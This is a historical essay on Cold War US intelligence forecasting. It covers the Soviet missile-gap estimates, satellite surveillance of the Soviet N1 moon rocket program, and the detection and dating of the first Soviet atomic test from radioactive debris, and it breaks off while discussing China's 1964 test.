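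That December the agencies assessed the launches in a special NIE, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The first satellite weighed 185 pounds and the second, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,120. Lifting them took engines powerful enough for an ICBM, so the launches were strong evidence about propulsion, but they were weak evidence about accuracy because a satellite can tolerate errors in its path that would make a missile useless. A warhead must also survive reentry, which the satellites did not have to do.

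A launch from a test range reveals almost nothing about how many missiles a country has ready. The agencies did not know which factories were working on ICBMs and had no direct evidence of bases for them. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy even doubted that ICBM flight tests had begun, because the first two rockets might have been rehearsals for the satellite launches.

### The Gaither report

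Four days after the second satellite launch, an advisory panel gave the National Security Council a much more alarming report, which historians call the Gaither report after the panel's first director, H. Rowan Gaither. The Security Resources Panel (1957) thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in ICBM development, and warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The panel wanted to raise the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its full program would have cost 44 billion dollars over five years; the annual defense budget was then 38 billion.

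The panel admitted that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and urged more intelligence collection even at some risk. It also noted that the Soviet Union had recently built few long-range bombers, and concluded that Moscow was probably shifting its effort to missiles. This was a reasonable guess, but it used the failure of the bomber forecast to support a missile forecast. Low bomber production could equally have meant that Soviet leaders were spending less on intercontinental weapons than Americans assumed.

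### From test launches to 500 missiles

The December 1957 estimate shows how analysts projected a force of hundreds of missiles from four rocket launches. They first estimated how long testing would take. They thought an acceptable missile would need 20 to 50 test flights, and that Soviet engineers could work up to three or four flights a month. Testing would then take between five months (20 flights at four a month) and almost 17 months (50 flights at three a month), so the first ten missiles would be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

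The analysts then assumed that Soviet factories would start by making 6 or 7 missiles a month and reach 40 a month after 10 to 14 months. To supply military units with 500 missiles, the factories would have to make more than 700, because the rest would go to tests, training and spares. If output rose steadily over the first year, they would make about 280 missiles, then need another ten or eleven months at the full rate to reach 700. The total is a little under two years. The agencies allowed two years, or at most three, after the first missiles were ready.

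Finally, the analysts checked whether the Soviet Union could afford the launch sites. They imagined 50 bases with five launchers each and about 28,000 men in the launch and guidance crews. They estimated the cost at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending on how well the bases could withstand a nuclear attack. In another version, 50 trains of more than 100 cars each would carry the missiles around the country. The analysts concluded that the Soviet economy could support any of these systems.

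Nobody had observed a missile factory or an operational base. The agencies had chosen the figure of 500 arbitrarily, then chosen a production rate that would reach it. The CIA's next full estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), explained in a footnote that 100 and 500 missiles were measures of Soviet capacity rather than estimates of the likely stockpile. But it gave no forecast of the likely stockpile, so officials had only the capacity figures to use. In the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son told a senior White House aide that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly 1961.

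### How analysts explained the slow tests

The first check on this reasoning was the number of Soviet tests. By August 1958 American intelligence had detected only four to six full-range ICBM tests in a year, far fewer than three or four a month. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) records how the agencies responded. In May 1958 they delayed their projected date for the first operational missiles by six months. In November they raised their estimate of the time needed to build up to 500 missiles from about two years to probably three, because they now thought production and launch sites would take longer.

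In November the agencies did not change their estimated date for the first Soviet missiles, although tests were still rare. This was partly because the tests so far had succeeded, and partly because the agencies increasingly suspected that Soviet engineers tested differently and might need fewer long-range flights. That was possible, but a small or slow program would also produce few tests, and the agencies had no strong independent evidence that the Soviet approach was different.

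The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (November 1959) judged that the Soviet missile program was orderly and not a "crash" effort. The intelligence agencies still had no evidence of operational launch sites and did not know whether series production had begun. Even so, they advised officials to assume, for planning purposes, that about ten missiles would be operational by 1 January 1960. By August 1960 the agencies had adopted this cautious planning assumption as their actual estimate, although the Army and Navy objected.

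### Khrushchev's boasts

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the high estimates. He said the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages, and in January 1959 he announced that series production of ICBMs had begun. Such claims affected American analysts' judgments, though the analysts did not simply believe him. In December 1958, partly because of statements by Soviet officials, the agencies changed their assessment of a limited ICBM force that year from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely".

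The CIA's 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* on missiles supports the agencies' belief in series production by citing the time since the first tests, the success of the tests and their increased rate since early 1959. An exhaustive review had failed to establish any production rate.

Khrushchev's boasts about missile numbers should have counted for very little. A leader with hundreds of missiles might advertise them to deter an attack, and a leader with only a few has an even stronger motive to exaggerate, so such boasts are about as likely in either case (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Soviet announcements had earned some trust because the satellites and missile tests were real. But American instruments could detect those launches, and outsiders had no similar way to check production claims because they couldn't count the missiles leaving a factory.

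A secret source did contradict the boasts. According to a footnote in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), senior Soviet officers connected with missiles had called the suggestion that the country had hundreds of ICBMs "idle talk" for the present. The officers also expected the Soviet Union to build such a force later, as most American analysts already did.

### The estimates of 1960 and 1961

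In February 1960 the agencies changed their approach and asked how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. They calculated that 400 to 500 on launchers by mid-1961 could severely damage America's bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. But building that many would take a crash program, and they saw no sign of one, so they estimated 140 to 200. The Air Force's estimate for mid-1961 was within that range, at 185. But the Air Force predicted 640 by mid-1963, compared with the majority's 350 to 450, because it believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority.

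By August the disagreement was wider. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (1960), the agencies described three possible Soviet programs, and each chose the one it found most likely. The CIA's director chose the program with 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force chose the one with 700, and the Army and Navy chose the one with 200. The table below shows the matching figures for mid-1961, from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union had deployed about four ICBMs by then.

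| Date of estimate | Forecast | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototype missiles | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | No operational site found by November 1959 |
| December 1957 | Capacity for 500 missiles | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | About 4 in 1961 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 missiles | 1960 | No more than about 4 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 500 missiles | 1961 or 1962 | About 4 in 1961 |
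| February 1960 | 140 to 200 missiles on launchers | Mid-1961 | About 4 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 | Mid-1961 | About 4 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers | Mid-1961 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, including some at the test range | September 1961 | About 4, not counting the test range |

The June 1961 estimate still projected missile numbers from factory capacity. The analysts reasoned that one large plant could have begun production in early 1959 and reached 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960, roughly a third of the rate they had assumed in 1957. It would have made 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961, of which 125 to 200 would have been available to military units. The analysts could not identify the plant, but they named Kuybyshev as the most likely city.

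They then argued that launch sites, which took 18 to 24 months to build, were the real limit. They thought the evidence supported at least two to four operational sites, each probably with four or six launchers, or 8 to 24 in total. They estimated 50 to 100 launchers, so most of their estimate was an allowance for sites that American intelligence might have missed.

### The dissents and the missing launch sites

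The agencies disagreed mainly about how large this allowance should be. The Air Force, which had its own missile program to argue for, estimated at least 120 launchers in June 1961. It blamed the lack of evidence on Soviet secrecy and poor coverage. It also expected that if some of its suspected sites turned out to be false, others would "undoubtedly" replace them, so ruling out sites one by one could never have lowered its estimate much.

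The State Department's intelligence director put the probable number at 75 to 125. He also wanted the estimate to include the largest force consistent with the evidence, which he thought was about 200. This was a sensible way to give officials a worst case without presenting it as the most likely one.

The Army and Navy estimated "a few". They argued that the missile was so large, and so dependent on railways, that the agencies would have detected any substantial construction program. Evidence from the test range supported their view. Soviet engineers had usually built a trial launch site there before or alongside the first operational one, but work on what looked like a trial ICBM site had become visible only in 1960. In August 1960 the Army had already complained that the other agencies were setting aside negative evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

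A calculation with invented numbers shows why the Army had a point. Suppose that American photographs covered only 20% of the likely areas, that analysts would recognize any site they saw, and that the sites were scattered at random. The chance of missing every site would be about 51% if there were 3 of them, but only 7% if there were 12. Finding none would be more than 7 times as likely with the small program as with the large one, so it would be evidence for the small program even with such poor coverage. That evidence would be weaker if analysts could mistake a launch site for something else, or if the Soviets had deliberately built where American aircraft did not fly.

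The Army and Navy's estimate of the current Soviet missile force was much more accurate than their forecast. They predicted 50 to 100 launchers by mid-1962 and 150 to 300 by mid-1964, but admitted that they had no firm evidence about Soviet plans.

### U-2 flights and CORONA satellites

A U-2 could take detailed photographs, but each flight covered only a narrow strip of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also limited the flights because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the flights over their territory. His planned route would have taken him over Plesetsk in the northwest, one of the most strongly suspected ICBM sites.

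The U-2 flights had photographed the main test range at Tyuratam, but they had missed much of the region where ICBMs were most likely to be, along the railways from around Moscow to Lake Baikal. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the places the U-2s had not photographed, and nobody could refute this without photographing those places.

CORONA, a secret American satellite program, made that possible. Its satellites took photographs and dropped the film by parachute in capsules that aircraft caught in midair. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Its camera could distinguish objects about 40 feet across, which was much less detailed than a U-2 photograph, but later cameras improved this to about 6 feet.

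Even the early satellite photographs were good enough to find ICBM sites. A site had rail spurs, large buildings for assembling missiles, and pairs of launchers several miles apart, and it took more than a year to build. Analysts had also learned what to look for from detailed U-2 photographs of Tyuratam, and they could search the satellite photographs for similar sites.

In February 1961 the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was, it favored the United States. This embarrassed President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap. The intelligence agencies did not lower their estimate of Soviet missiles enough to match McNamara's statement until September, after more satellite missions over the summer. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

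The September estimate, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies listed five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including Plesetsk. They had not suspected two of them before, so LeMay was right that unseen territory could hide launch sites. But they found that many of the places they had suspected contained no missiles. The Air Force still dissented, although it cut its own figure from at least 120 to about 50.

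### Why the Soviet Union built few of its first missile

The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was an excellent space rocket but a poor weapon. It weighed 450,000 to 500,000 pounds, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. Each missile needed at least five large rail tank cars' worth of propellant at the site. Preparing one for launch could take up to 20 hours, enough time for American bombers to destroy it on the ground.

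The agencies concluded in September 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and to develop a smaller missile quickly. According to a memorandum written shortly before the revision and published by the Office of the Historian, the earlier estimates were wrong because analysts had assumed that the Soviets were deploying the R-7, their first missile, at a steady, deliberate pace. The analysts had known about the R-7's size and fuel for some time, but treated them as obstacles to deployment rather than reasons for the Soviets to wait for a better missile.

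CORONA may have given Soviet leaders another reason not to build R-7 sites, since the satellites could find them. But if they decided this in about 1958, two years before the first successful CORONA mission, the satellites cannot have been the original reason.

### Was the method reasonable?

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* later called the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The best evidence that they were reasonable is the agencies' success with shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they predicted that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would have 250 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which threatened Europe and Asia. In September 1961, with much better photographs, they estimated 250 to 300 launchers. They had been almost exactly right about the number, though wrong to think the missiles were mobile.

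So the analysts had not exaggerated what Soviet industry could do. Soviet leaders were deploying hundreds of missiles, but not the kind that could reach the United States. The analysts also had much more evidence about the shorter-range missiles. By the end of 1957 they knew of about 100 test firings of the 700-mile missile.

Projecting from factory capacity was a reasonable way to estimate ICBM numbers in 1957. The United States needed years to build its own missiles and warning radars, so officials had to know what the Soviet Union might have in 1960 or 1961. Little of that force would have existed yet, so the absence of launch sites was weak evidence against it. The mistake was treating a possible force as a likely one, which the agencies' footnotes warned against.

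The defense is much weaker for the 1960 estimates. At four or six launchers per site, the agencies' own later figures, a force of 140 to 200 launchers would need between 23 and 50 sites. If each site took at least 18 months to build, almost all of those due by mid-1961 had to be under construction by February 1960, when the agencies made the forecast, yet they could not positively identify any. Because coverage was poor, they could not rule out such a force, but that did not make it probable. The Army and Navy had the same evidence, and by August they had cut their figure for mid-1961 from about 140 to 50.

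The agencies later made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their projections in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. The Soviet Union had been able to build a large ICBM force for years before its leaders decided to do so.

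## Satellite photographs of the secret Soviet lunar program

American intelligence agencies used the same satellites that had disproved the missile gap to follow a secret Soviet project to land a person on the Moon. From 1963 they watched the Soviets build a launch site comparable to the one NASA was building for the Apollo program. They correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would not get to the Moon first, but they thought Soviet leaders weren't trying to. In fact, those leaders had ordered a landing by 1968, and the program was falling behind.

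### The N1 rocket

The project depended on a giant rocket called the N1, designed under Sergei Korolev. The Soviet government approved it in September 1962 for purposes ranging from a space station to flights to Mars. As Day and Siddiqi recount in *Moon in the Crosshairs* (2003), Soviet leaders probably dismissed President Kennedy's 1961 promise of a Moon landing as bluster. By 1963 they could see that Apollo was serious. On 3 August 1964 they ordered a landing in 1967 or 1968, in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

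The N1 flew four times without a crew, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. Every flight failed before reaching orbit, and the government suspended the program in May 1974.

### Measuring the launch site

In the summer of 1963, CORONA photographs showed new construction at Tyuratam, the test range the Soviets called Baikonur. The first buildings were barracks, which showed only that a large construction crew was coming. Analysts at the CIA-run National Photographic Interpretation Center suspected a space project because of the location. Workers were cutting roads toward the pad that had launched Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, shortening the trip from 19 kilometers to about 4.

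The analysts named the site Complex J. In September 1964 they saw workers digging a pit much larger than any missile silo and different in shape. They concluded that the site was for a large space or research program, but couldn't tell whether the goal was the Moon or a space station. Soviet planners had intended the N1 for a space station when construction began, but later changed their minds.

In October 1965 the CIA estimated the size of the whole program from the size of its buildings. Its analysts measured the main assembly hall at 243 meters long, about 175 meters wide and 53 meters high. The actual hall was 240 by 190 by 60 meters. The analysts used a Soviet construction price list to estimate that the launch complex cost $300 million to $360 million. Apollo's launch complex had taken slightly more than 2% of Apollo's budget, so they assumed a share of 2% to 3% for the Soviet complex.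 That gave a total of $10 billion to $18 billion, and they concluded that the program was "comparable in size" to Apollo.

The measurements were good, but the percentage was a guess based on American practice. If the launch complex had taken 5% of the Soviet budget, the total would have been only $6 billion to $7 billion. The true share may well have been higher than the analysts assumed, because the Soviets saved money on engine tests and other things.

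In December 1967 satellites finally photographed the rocket on its pad. Analysts measured its height as 335 feet, 3% less than the true figure. The object on the pad was a full-size model that launch crews were using for practice, and they took it back indoors the day after CORONA photographed it.

Thrust was harder to estimate than height. In March 1967 the agencies put it at 8 to 16 million pounds, and the true figure was just under 10 million. By June 1969 they had narrowed their range to 12–14 million pounds, which excluded the true figure. Better photographs had made them more confident about the rocket's size, but its thrust also depended on engines they had never seen. *Peeking behind the iron curtain*, in The Space Review, quotes a recently released passage from the 1971 estimate in which the agencies admitted that the figures came from photographs and an assumption of "probable state-of-the-art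 engine technology".

### Forecasts of a Soviet landing

The agencies' forecasts changed a good deal over twelve years. All of those below come from NIEs or updates to them, except the one of April 1963, which comes from a CIA memorandum:

| Date | Judgment about Soviet aims | Forecast landing date | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | Assumed a lunar program, without evidence | About 1969 at the earliest | No landing program |
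| April 1963 | "Better than even" chance of competing with Apollo | None | Landing not yet approved |
| January 1965 | Landing before Apollo "probably is not a Soviet objective" | None | Leaders had ordered a landing in 1967 or 1968 |
| March 1967 | Probably not competing | Probably 1970 or 1971 | Leaders had just ordered a landing by December 1968 |
| April 1968 | Not competing | Late 1971 or 1972 | N1 not yet flown |
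| June 1969 | Not competing | Probably 1972 or later | First N1 had failed in February |
| July 1971 | Still intended a landing | 1975 or 1976 at the earliest | Third N1 had just failed |
| December 1973 | Still intended a landing, at low priority | Possibly by the end of the 1970s | Program suspended five months later |

Day and Siddiqi call the agencies "surprisingly accurate" about the schedule and about whether the Soviets could beat Apollo. That is fair on the question of who would win, but from 1965 on the agencies were wrong about Soviet aims. The CIA's 1963 judgment was wrong when the agency made it, but the decree of August 1964 made it look right.

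The agencies predicted the winner correctly because they reasoned from steps that the Soviets could not skip. *CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of March 1967*, an annotated version of the declassified text, shows that they used the pace of construction to judge that the launch system would not be ready for testing until about mid-1968. They then allowed at least a year for test flights, so the earliest possible landing was in mid-to-late 1969. They thought a landing a year or so later was more likely.

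Using launch pad construction to estimate when a rocket would fly was sounder than the method behind the missile forecasts of the 1950s. A rocket can't fly before its pad is ready, so an unfinished pad is strong evidence that a flight is not imminent.

The forecasts were much worse at predicting when a Soviet landing would happen, since it never did. From 1967 to 1971 the agencies kept moving the likely date later, and it was always at least two and a half years away. The CIA's *The Soviet Space Program* (1969) explains that the agencies had "assumed a high level of success" in choosing their dates. New rockets often fail, so this assumption was one reason the dates were too early.

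### Quarrels, money and engines

In June 1969 the agencies wrote that the slow pace of work at Complex J "does not suggest any degree of urgency". But a program short of money can look the same in satellite photographs as one that its leaders consider unimportant.

Money was short from the start. The defense ministry had promised 11 million roubles for the launch site in 1964, then cut the sum to 7 million. In May, Korolev warned Leonid Brezhnev, who became Soviet leader that October, that the money would run out within days and construction would stop. American analysts who studied photographs from early June reported that construction was continuing.

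The designers were also fighting each other. Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, refused to work with the fuels Korolev wanted, so Korolev had to turn to a less experienced engine builder. Glushko then backed a competing Moon rocket, and in October 1965 the responsible minister ordered that it be seriously considered as a replacement for the N1. Factories that were supposed to produce four N1s in a year produced one and a half. Sayre Stevens, who analyzed the Soviet space program for the CIA, later described the infighting as "the kind of stuff you don't see".

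The most damaging economy was the decision not to build a stand where all 30 of the N1's first-stage engines could be fired together on the ground. Stevens and his colleagues looked for such a stand but couldn't find one. They considered whether the Soviets might be clustering smaller, already tested rockets, but a NASA expert told Stevens that so many engines would never work together. Other CIA analysts suggested that the launch pads might double as test stands.

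Hardly anyone seems to have considered that the Soviets might skip the test. That possibility would have given analysts a reason to expect failures several years before the first N1 flew. They had good photographs of what the Soviets were building, but they filled the gaps by assuming the Soviets would work as careful American engineers would.

Intercepted signals gave a better picture of reliability, but only for rockets that had flown. The Soviets had a separate project to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, using the smaller Proton rocket and a spacecraft called Zond. American stations picked up telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft radios to the ground. The agencies also tracked the *Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, a Soviet communications ship that waited at Havana during flights around the Moon.

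By June 1969 American intelligence analysts knew that the version of the Proton rocket used for the Zond flights had failed in 7 of 11 launches, and that the Zond 5 capsule had slowed so sharply on its return that a crew would have felt up to 16 times the force of gravity. These setbacks were one reason they ruled out a Soviet landing in 1970. They had no such information about the N1 moon rocket.

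### The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon

In December 1968 NASA sent the crew of Apollo 8 into orbit around the Moon, on a flight it had planned for Earth orbit. Some people believed at the time that NASA was reacting to secret intelligence about the Zond project. In April the intelligence agencies had judged that a Soviet crew was unlikely to fly around the Moon before the second half of 1968, and more likely to do so in 1969.

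The best-known evidence for this explanation is a story published in 1988 by Frank Borman, the commander of Apollo 8. He recalled that Deke Slayton, the head of the astronaut office, told him in early August 1968 that the CIA had just learned of a Soviet plan to fly around the Moon by the end of the year. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 3)* considers this weak evidence. Borman was writing two decades later, neither man had made the decision, and Slayton's memoir attributes the decision entirely to the schedule.

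A CIA memorandum from October 1968 is harder to dismiss because it was written at the time. In it, Carl Duckett, who ran the agency's science directorate, described the likely flight as "a result of the direct intelligence support" that his analysts had given NASA. But he was listing his own staff's achievements, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

The evidence for the schedule is stronger. The Space Review's *Artemis 2, Apollo 8, and the problem with history* reports that the Lunar Module, which would carry astronauts down to the surface, would not be ready until March 1969. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, had expected the delay. *Tastes of Triumph*, a history of the program, reports that by July he was considering a flight to the Moon without the module. Such a flight would let NASA test the rest of its equipment without losing months.

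Soviet plans don't appear in NASA's official records of the decision or in Low's diary. Officials would have kept secret intelligence out of unclassified papers, so the omission is weaker evidence than it might seem. But newspapers had covered an earlier Zond flight, and Low could have mentioned that.

Delays to the Lunar Module were probably the main reason for the change, but intelligence made it easier to approve. NASA's leaders argued intensely over the risk, and *What If Apollo Astronauts Became Marooned in Lunar Orbit?* (2015) reports that warnings of a possible Soviet flight in December strengthened the supporters' case. The timing is also consistent with intelligence playing a part, since Zond 5 flew around the Moon and returned to Earth while the decision was pending. Low had proposed the flight in August, and NASA's head, James Webb, withheld final approval until after a test flight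 in October.

### A missed launch and a destroyed pad

The first N1 took off on 21 February 1969. After about 70 seconds its control system wrongly shut down all the engines, and the rocket crashed about 50 kilometers away. American intelligence missed the launch. The rocket never rose high enough for distant stations in Turkey to detect it, and nobody searched the satellite photographs for wreckage far from the pad.

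Analysts had expected a launch at about that time, but the 1971 estimate still recorded that the Soviets had apparently planned one for 22 February and "canceled it for unknown reasons". In June 1969 the agencies had reported "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". They had seen the pad sometimes occupied and sometimes empty, and took this to mean that crews were rehearsing. This was reasonable because crews had rehearsed before, but the pad would also have been empty after a launch.

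The second failure was much easier to see. On the night of 3 July 1969 an N1 rose about 200 meters, fell back and exploded, by some estimates with the force of 250 tons of TNT. Dino Brugioni, a senior official at the photographic center, recalled that seismic sensors had detected a large explosion at Tyuratam. Less than a day after the explosion, cosmonauts attended a Fourth of July party at the American embassy in Moscow. Some of them had watched the launch, and they seemed glum but revealed nothing.

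A CORONA satellite photographed the site on 3 August, and the film reached an analyst named Jack Rooney in the middle of the month. He saw a huge scorch mark on one of the two pads. The explosion had blown away the metal grilles over the exhaust trenches and knocked down a lightning tower. The damage was so severe that the rocket must have exploded on the pad or just above it. By the time American officials learned this, Apollo 11 had already landed on the Moon.

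The satellites could therefore reveal a failed launch if it damaged something they were already photographing. The agencies detected the third failure, in June 1971, by other means, probably including a new satellite that sensed the heat of rocket engines. After seeing two failures and slow repairs to the pad, they suggested that the rocket might have "inherent booster design problems". The suggestion was correct, but it came more than two years after the first N1 crashed.

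### Public doubt about the race

While American officials were studying photographs of the N1, many people in the West doubted that the Soviet Union was trying to reach the Moon. In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the British astronomer Bernard Lovell that his country had rejected plans for a crewed landing, at least for the time being. Lovell passed this on to NASA, and some newspapers claimed that the United States was racing against itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J* reports that CIA officials wondered whether the remark was a trick. Keldysh's statement was true when he made it, but it was out of date 13 months later.

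NASA had photographic evidence that the race was real but could not make it public. Webb told Congress several times that the Soviets were building a giant rocket, but he was responsible for NASA's budget, so skeptics had an obvious reason to discount what he said. According to The Space Review, when the rocket designer Wernher von Braun wanted to discuss the Soviet rocket, a CIA official told him that the information was still highly classified but that he could repeat Webb's statements.

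News of the July 1969 explosion reached the press that November, but Soviet officials spent the 1970s persuading many Western journalists that their country had never planned a landing. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* notes that even the American newsreader Walter Cronkite repeated the claim. The Western public did not see an accurate outline of the N1 until 1980, when an aviation magazine printed one from a secret estimate. In August 1989 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* published an account of the program, "How We Didn't Get To The Moon".

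## Test preparations and fallout as signs of a nuclear program

American intelligence missed the first N1 crash because the rocket came down far from any site it was monitoring by satellite. A nuclear explosion above ground is much easier to detect, because winds can carry its radioactive debris halfway around the world. American agencies used such debris to detect the first Soviet test in 1949 and to learn what kind of bomb China tested in 1964, but they had expected both tests to come later. In 1998 they failed to predict India's tests, although they had detected Indian preparations for a test less than three years earlier.

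### The forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953

In October 1946, American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) points out that further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The CIA repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

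The analysts estimated such a late date mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little even of this low-grade ore, and the analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits it was already mining in the Urals.

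They did have indirect evidence of a large Soviet program. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three rail cars of the Bitterfeld calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

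In a June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed the idea because they thought the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. But by Ord's figures, the American plutonium program had used only about 500 tons of uranium, so even these low estimates left enough for a first bomb. A shortage of ore would have limited the number of Soviet bombs much more than it delayed the first. The report gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, four months after the actual first test.

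After the test, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. Burr (2009) recounts that the committee chairman then read out the agency's estimate of mid-1953. Hillenkoetter's claim was roughly true of the earliest date the agency had considered possible, but the date it had called most probable was nearly four years too late.

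### Catching the debris

When Lewis Strauss joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, he discovered that nobody was watching for foreign nuclear tests and pressed the military to start. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Robert Oppenheimer thought there was little chance of collecting debris from a thousand miles away. But Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small company called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into particles big enough for a filter to catch.

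American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved Henriques right, while the alternatives did badly. *To Catch a Bug* (Gordin, 2009) reports that seismometers more than 500 miles away could not detect even the largest of these explosions, which was equal to 49,000 tons of TNT.

By the spring of 1949, American weather planes were regularly flying over the North Pacific and the Arctic with filters exposed to the air. Technicians measured each filter with a Geiger counter, and any reading above a set level triggered an alert. By the start of September there had been 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as volcanic eruptions. An alert on its own was very weak evidence of a Soviet test, but the Air Force could use such a sensitive alarm because chemists examined the filters afterwards and could recognize false alarms.

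On 3 September, five days after the Soviet test, two filters on a plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive material that measured 85 and 153 counts per minute. The Air Force had lowered its alert level from 100 to 50 only a month earlier, and under the old level only the second filter would have triggered an alert. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights helped collect more than 500 radioactive samples.

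The program nearly lost its funding at the same time. According to an account co-written by one of its officials and held by the National Security Archive, on 16 September a Pentagon research board ordered the program to stop spending. Its managers had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

### How isotopes dated the explosion

A nuclear explosion creates many radioactive isotopes at the same moment. Each one decays at its own rate, so the ratio between two of them shows how much time has passed:

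age = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Here R₀ is the ratio just after an explosion, R is the ratio in the sample, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the decay rates of the two isotopes (0.693 divided by the half-life).

Tracerlab's chemists found molybdenum-99 (half-life 2.75 days) and zirconium-95 (64 days). By 7 September, nine days after the explosion, the ratio of molybdenum to zirconium would have fallen to about 11% of its starting value. A 10% error in measuring that ratio would shift the estimated date of the explosion by less than ten hours. With barium-140 (about 13 days) in place of molybdenum, the same error would shift it by about two days. Short-lived isotopes therefore give the most precise dates, but only if chemists get the sample before the isotopes decay.

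The chemists also checked whether all the isotopes had formed at the same time, as they would in an explosion. A reactor produces isotopes continuously, so a leak from one would contain isotopes of different ages.

Accounts differ on how precisely the Americans dated the explosion. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with placing it within an hour of the true time, while Gordin writes that the Americans settled on 27 August, two days early. The documents Burr describes give ranges, such as 26 to 29 August and 27 to 30 August. These ranges all include the correct date, and they are probably the best guide to what officials knew because they come from papers written that September.

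The Navy confirmed the result with rainwater samples it had gathered itself, so the two results were largely independent. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford describe in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* how their laboratory collected rain from clean aluminum roofs in Alaska and Washington. Its chemists added aluminum sulphate, which carried the radioactive particles to the bottom of the tank. The laboratory had asked for $80,000 for a network of these stations, while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. The Navy could say only that the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August.

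The debris showed that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a shell of natural uranium, much like the American bomb whose design Soviet spies had stolen. It revealed much less about where the bomb had exploded, because analysts had to estimate the winds over the Soviet Union. They later found weak signals of the explosion in recordings from two acoustic stations, and apparently used these to locate the test site to within 100 miles. The debris could not show how many more bombs the Soviets had.

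President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimates office had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The office had little contact with scientific intelligence, and its analysts had not seen the evidence of the test.

Scientists could also use debris to check a rival's claims. In August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviets tested a new device four days later. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled that he and his colleagues worked out from the debris that the device consisted of alternating layers of uranium and a hydrogen fuel. This design was more limited than that of the hydrogen bomb the United States had tested in 1952.

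### The forecast of China's first test

By the 1960s the United States could photograph Chinese nuclear sites from U-2s and satellites. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) recounts that in 1963 analysts found a small reactor at Baotou in northern China. They expected China to make its first bomb from plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had. They also knew of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou but did not think it would be large enough to supply a bomb.

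In early August 1964, satellites photographed a suspicious site at Lop Nor, in the desert of western China. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) describes a 325-foot tower at the center of a partly finished circle nearly four miles across, with workers building bunkers and instrument sites nearby. US intelligence agencies were now convinced that this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months.

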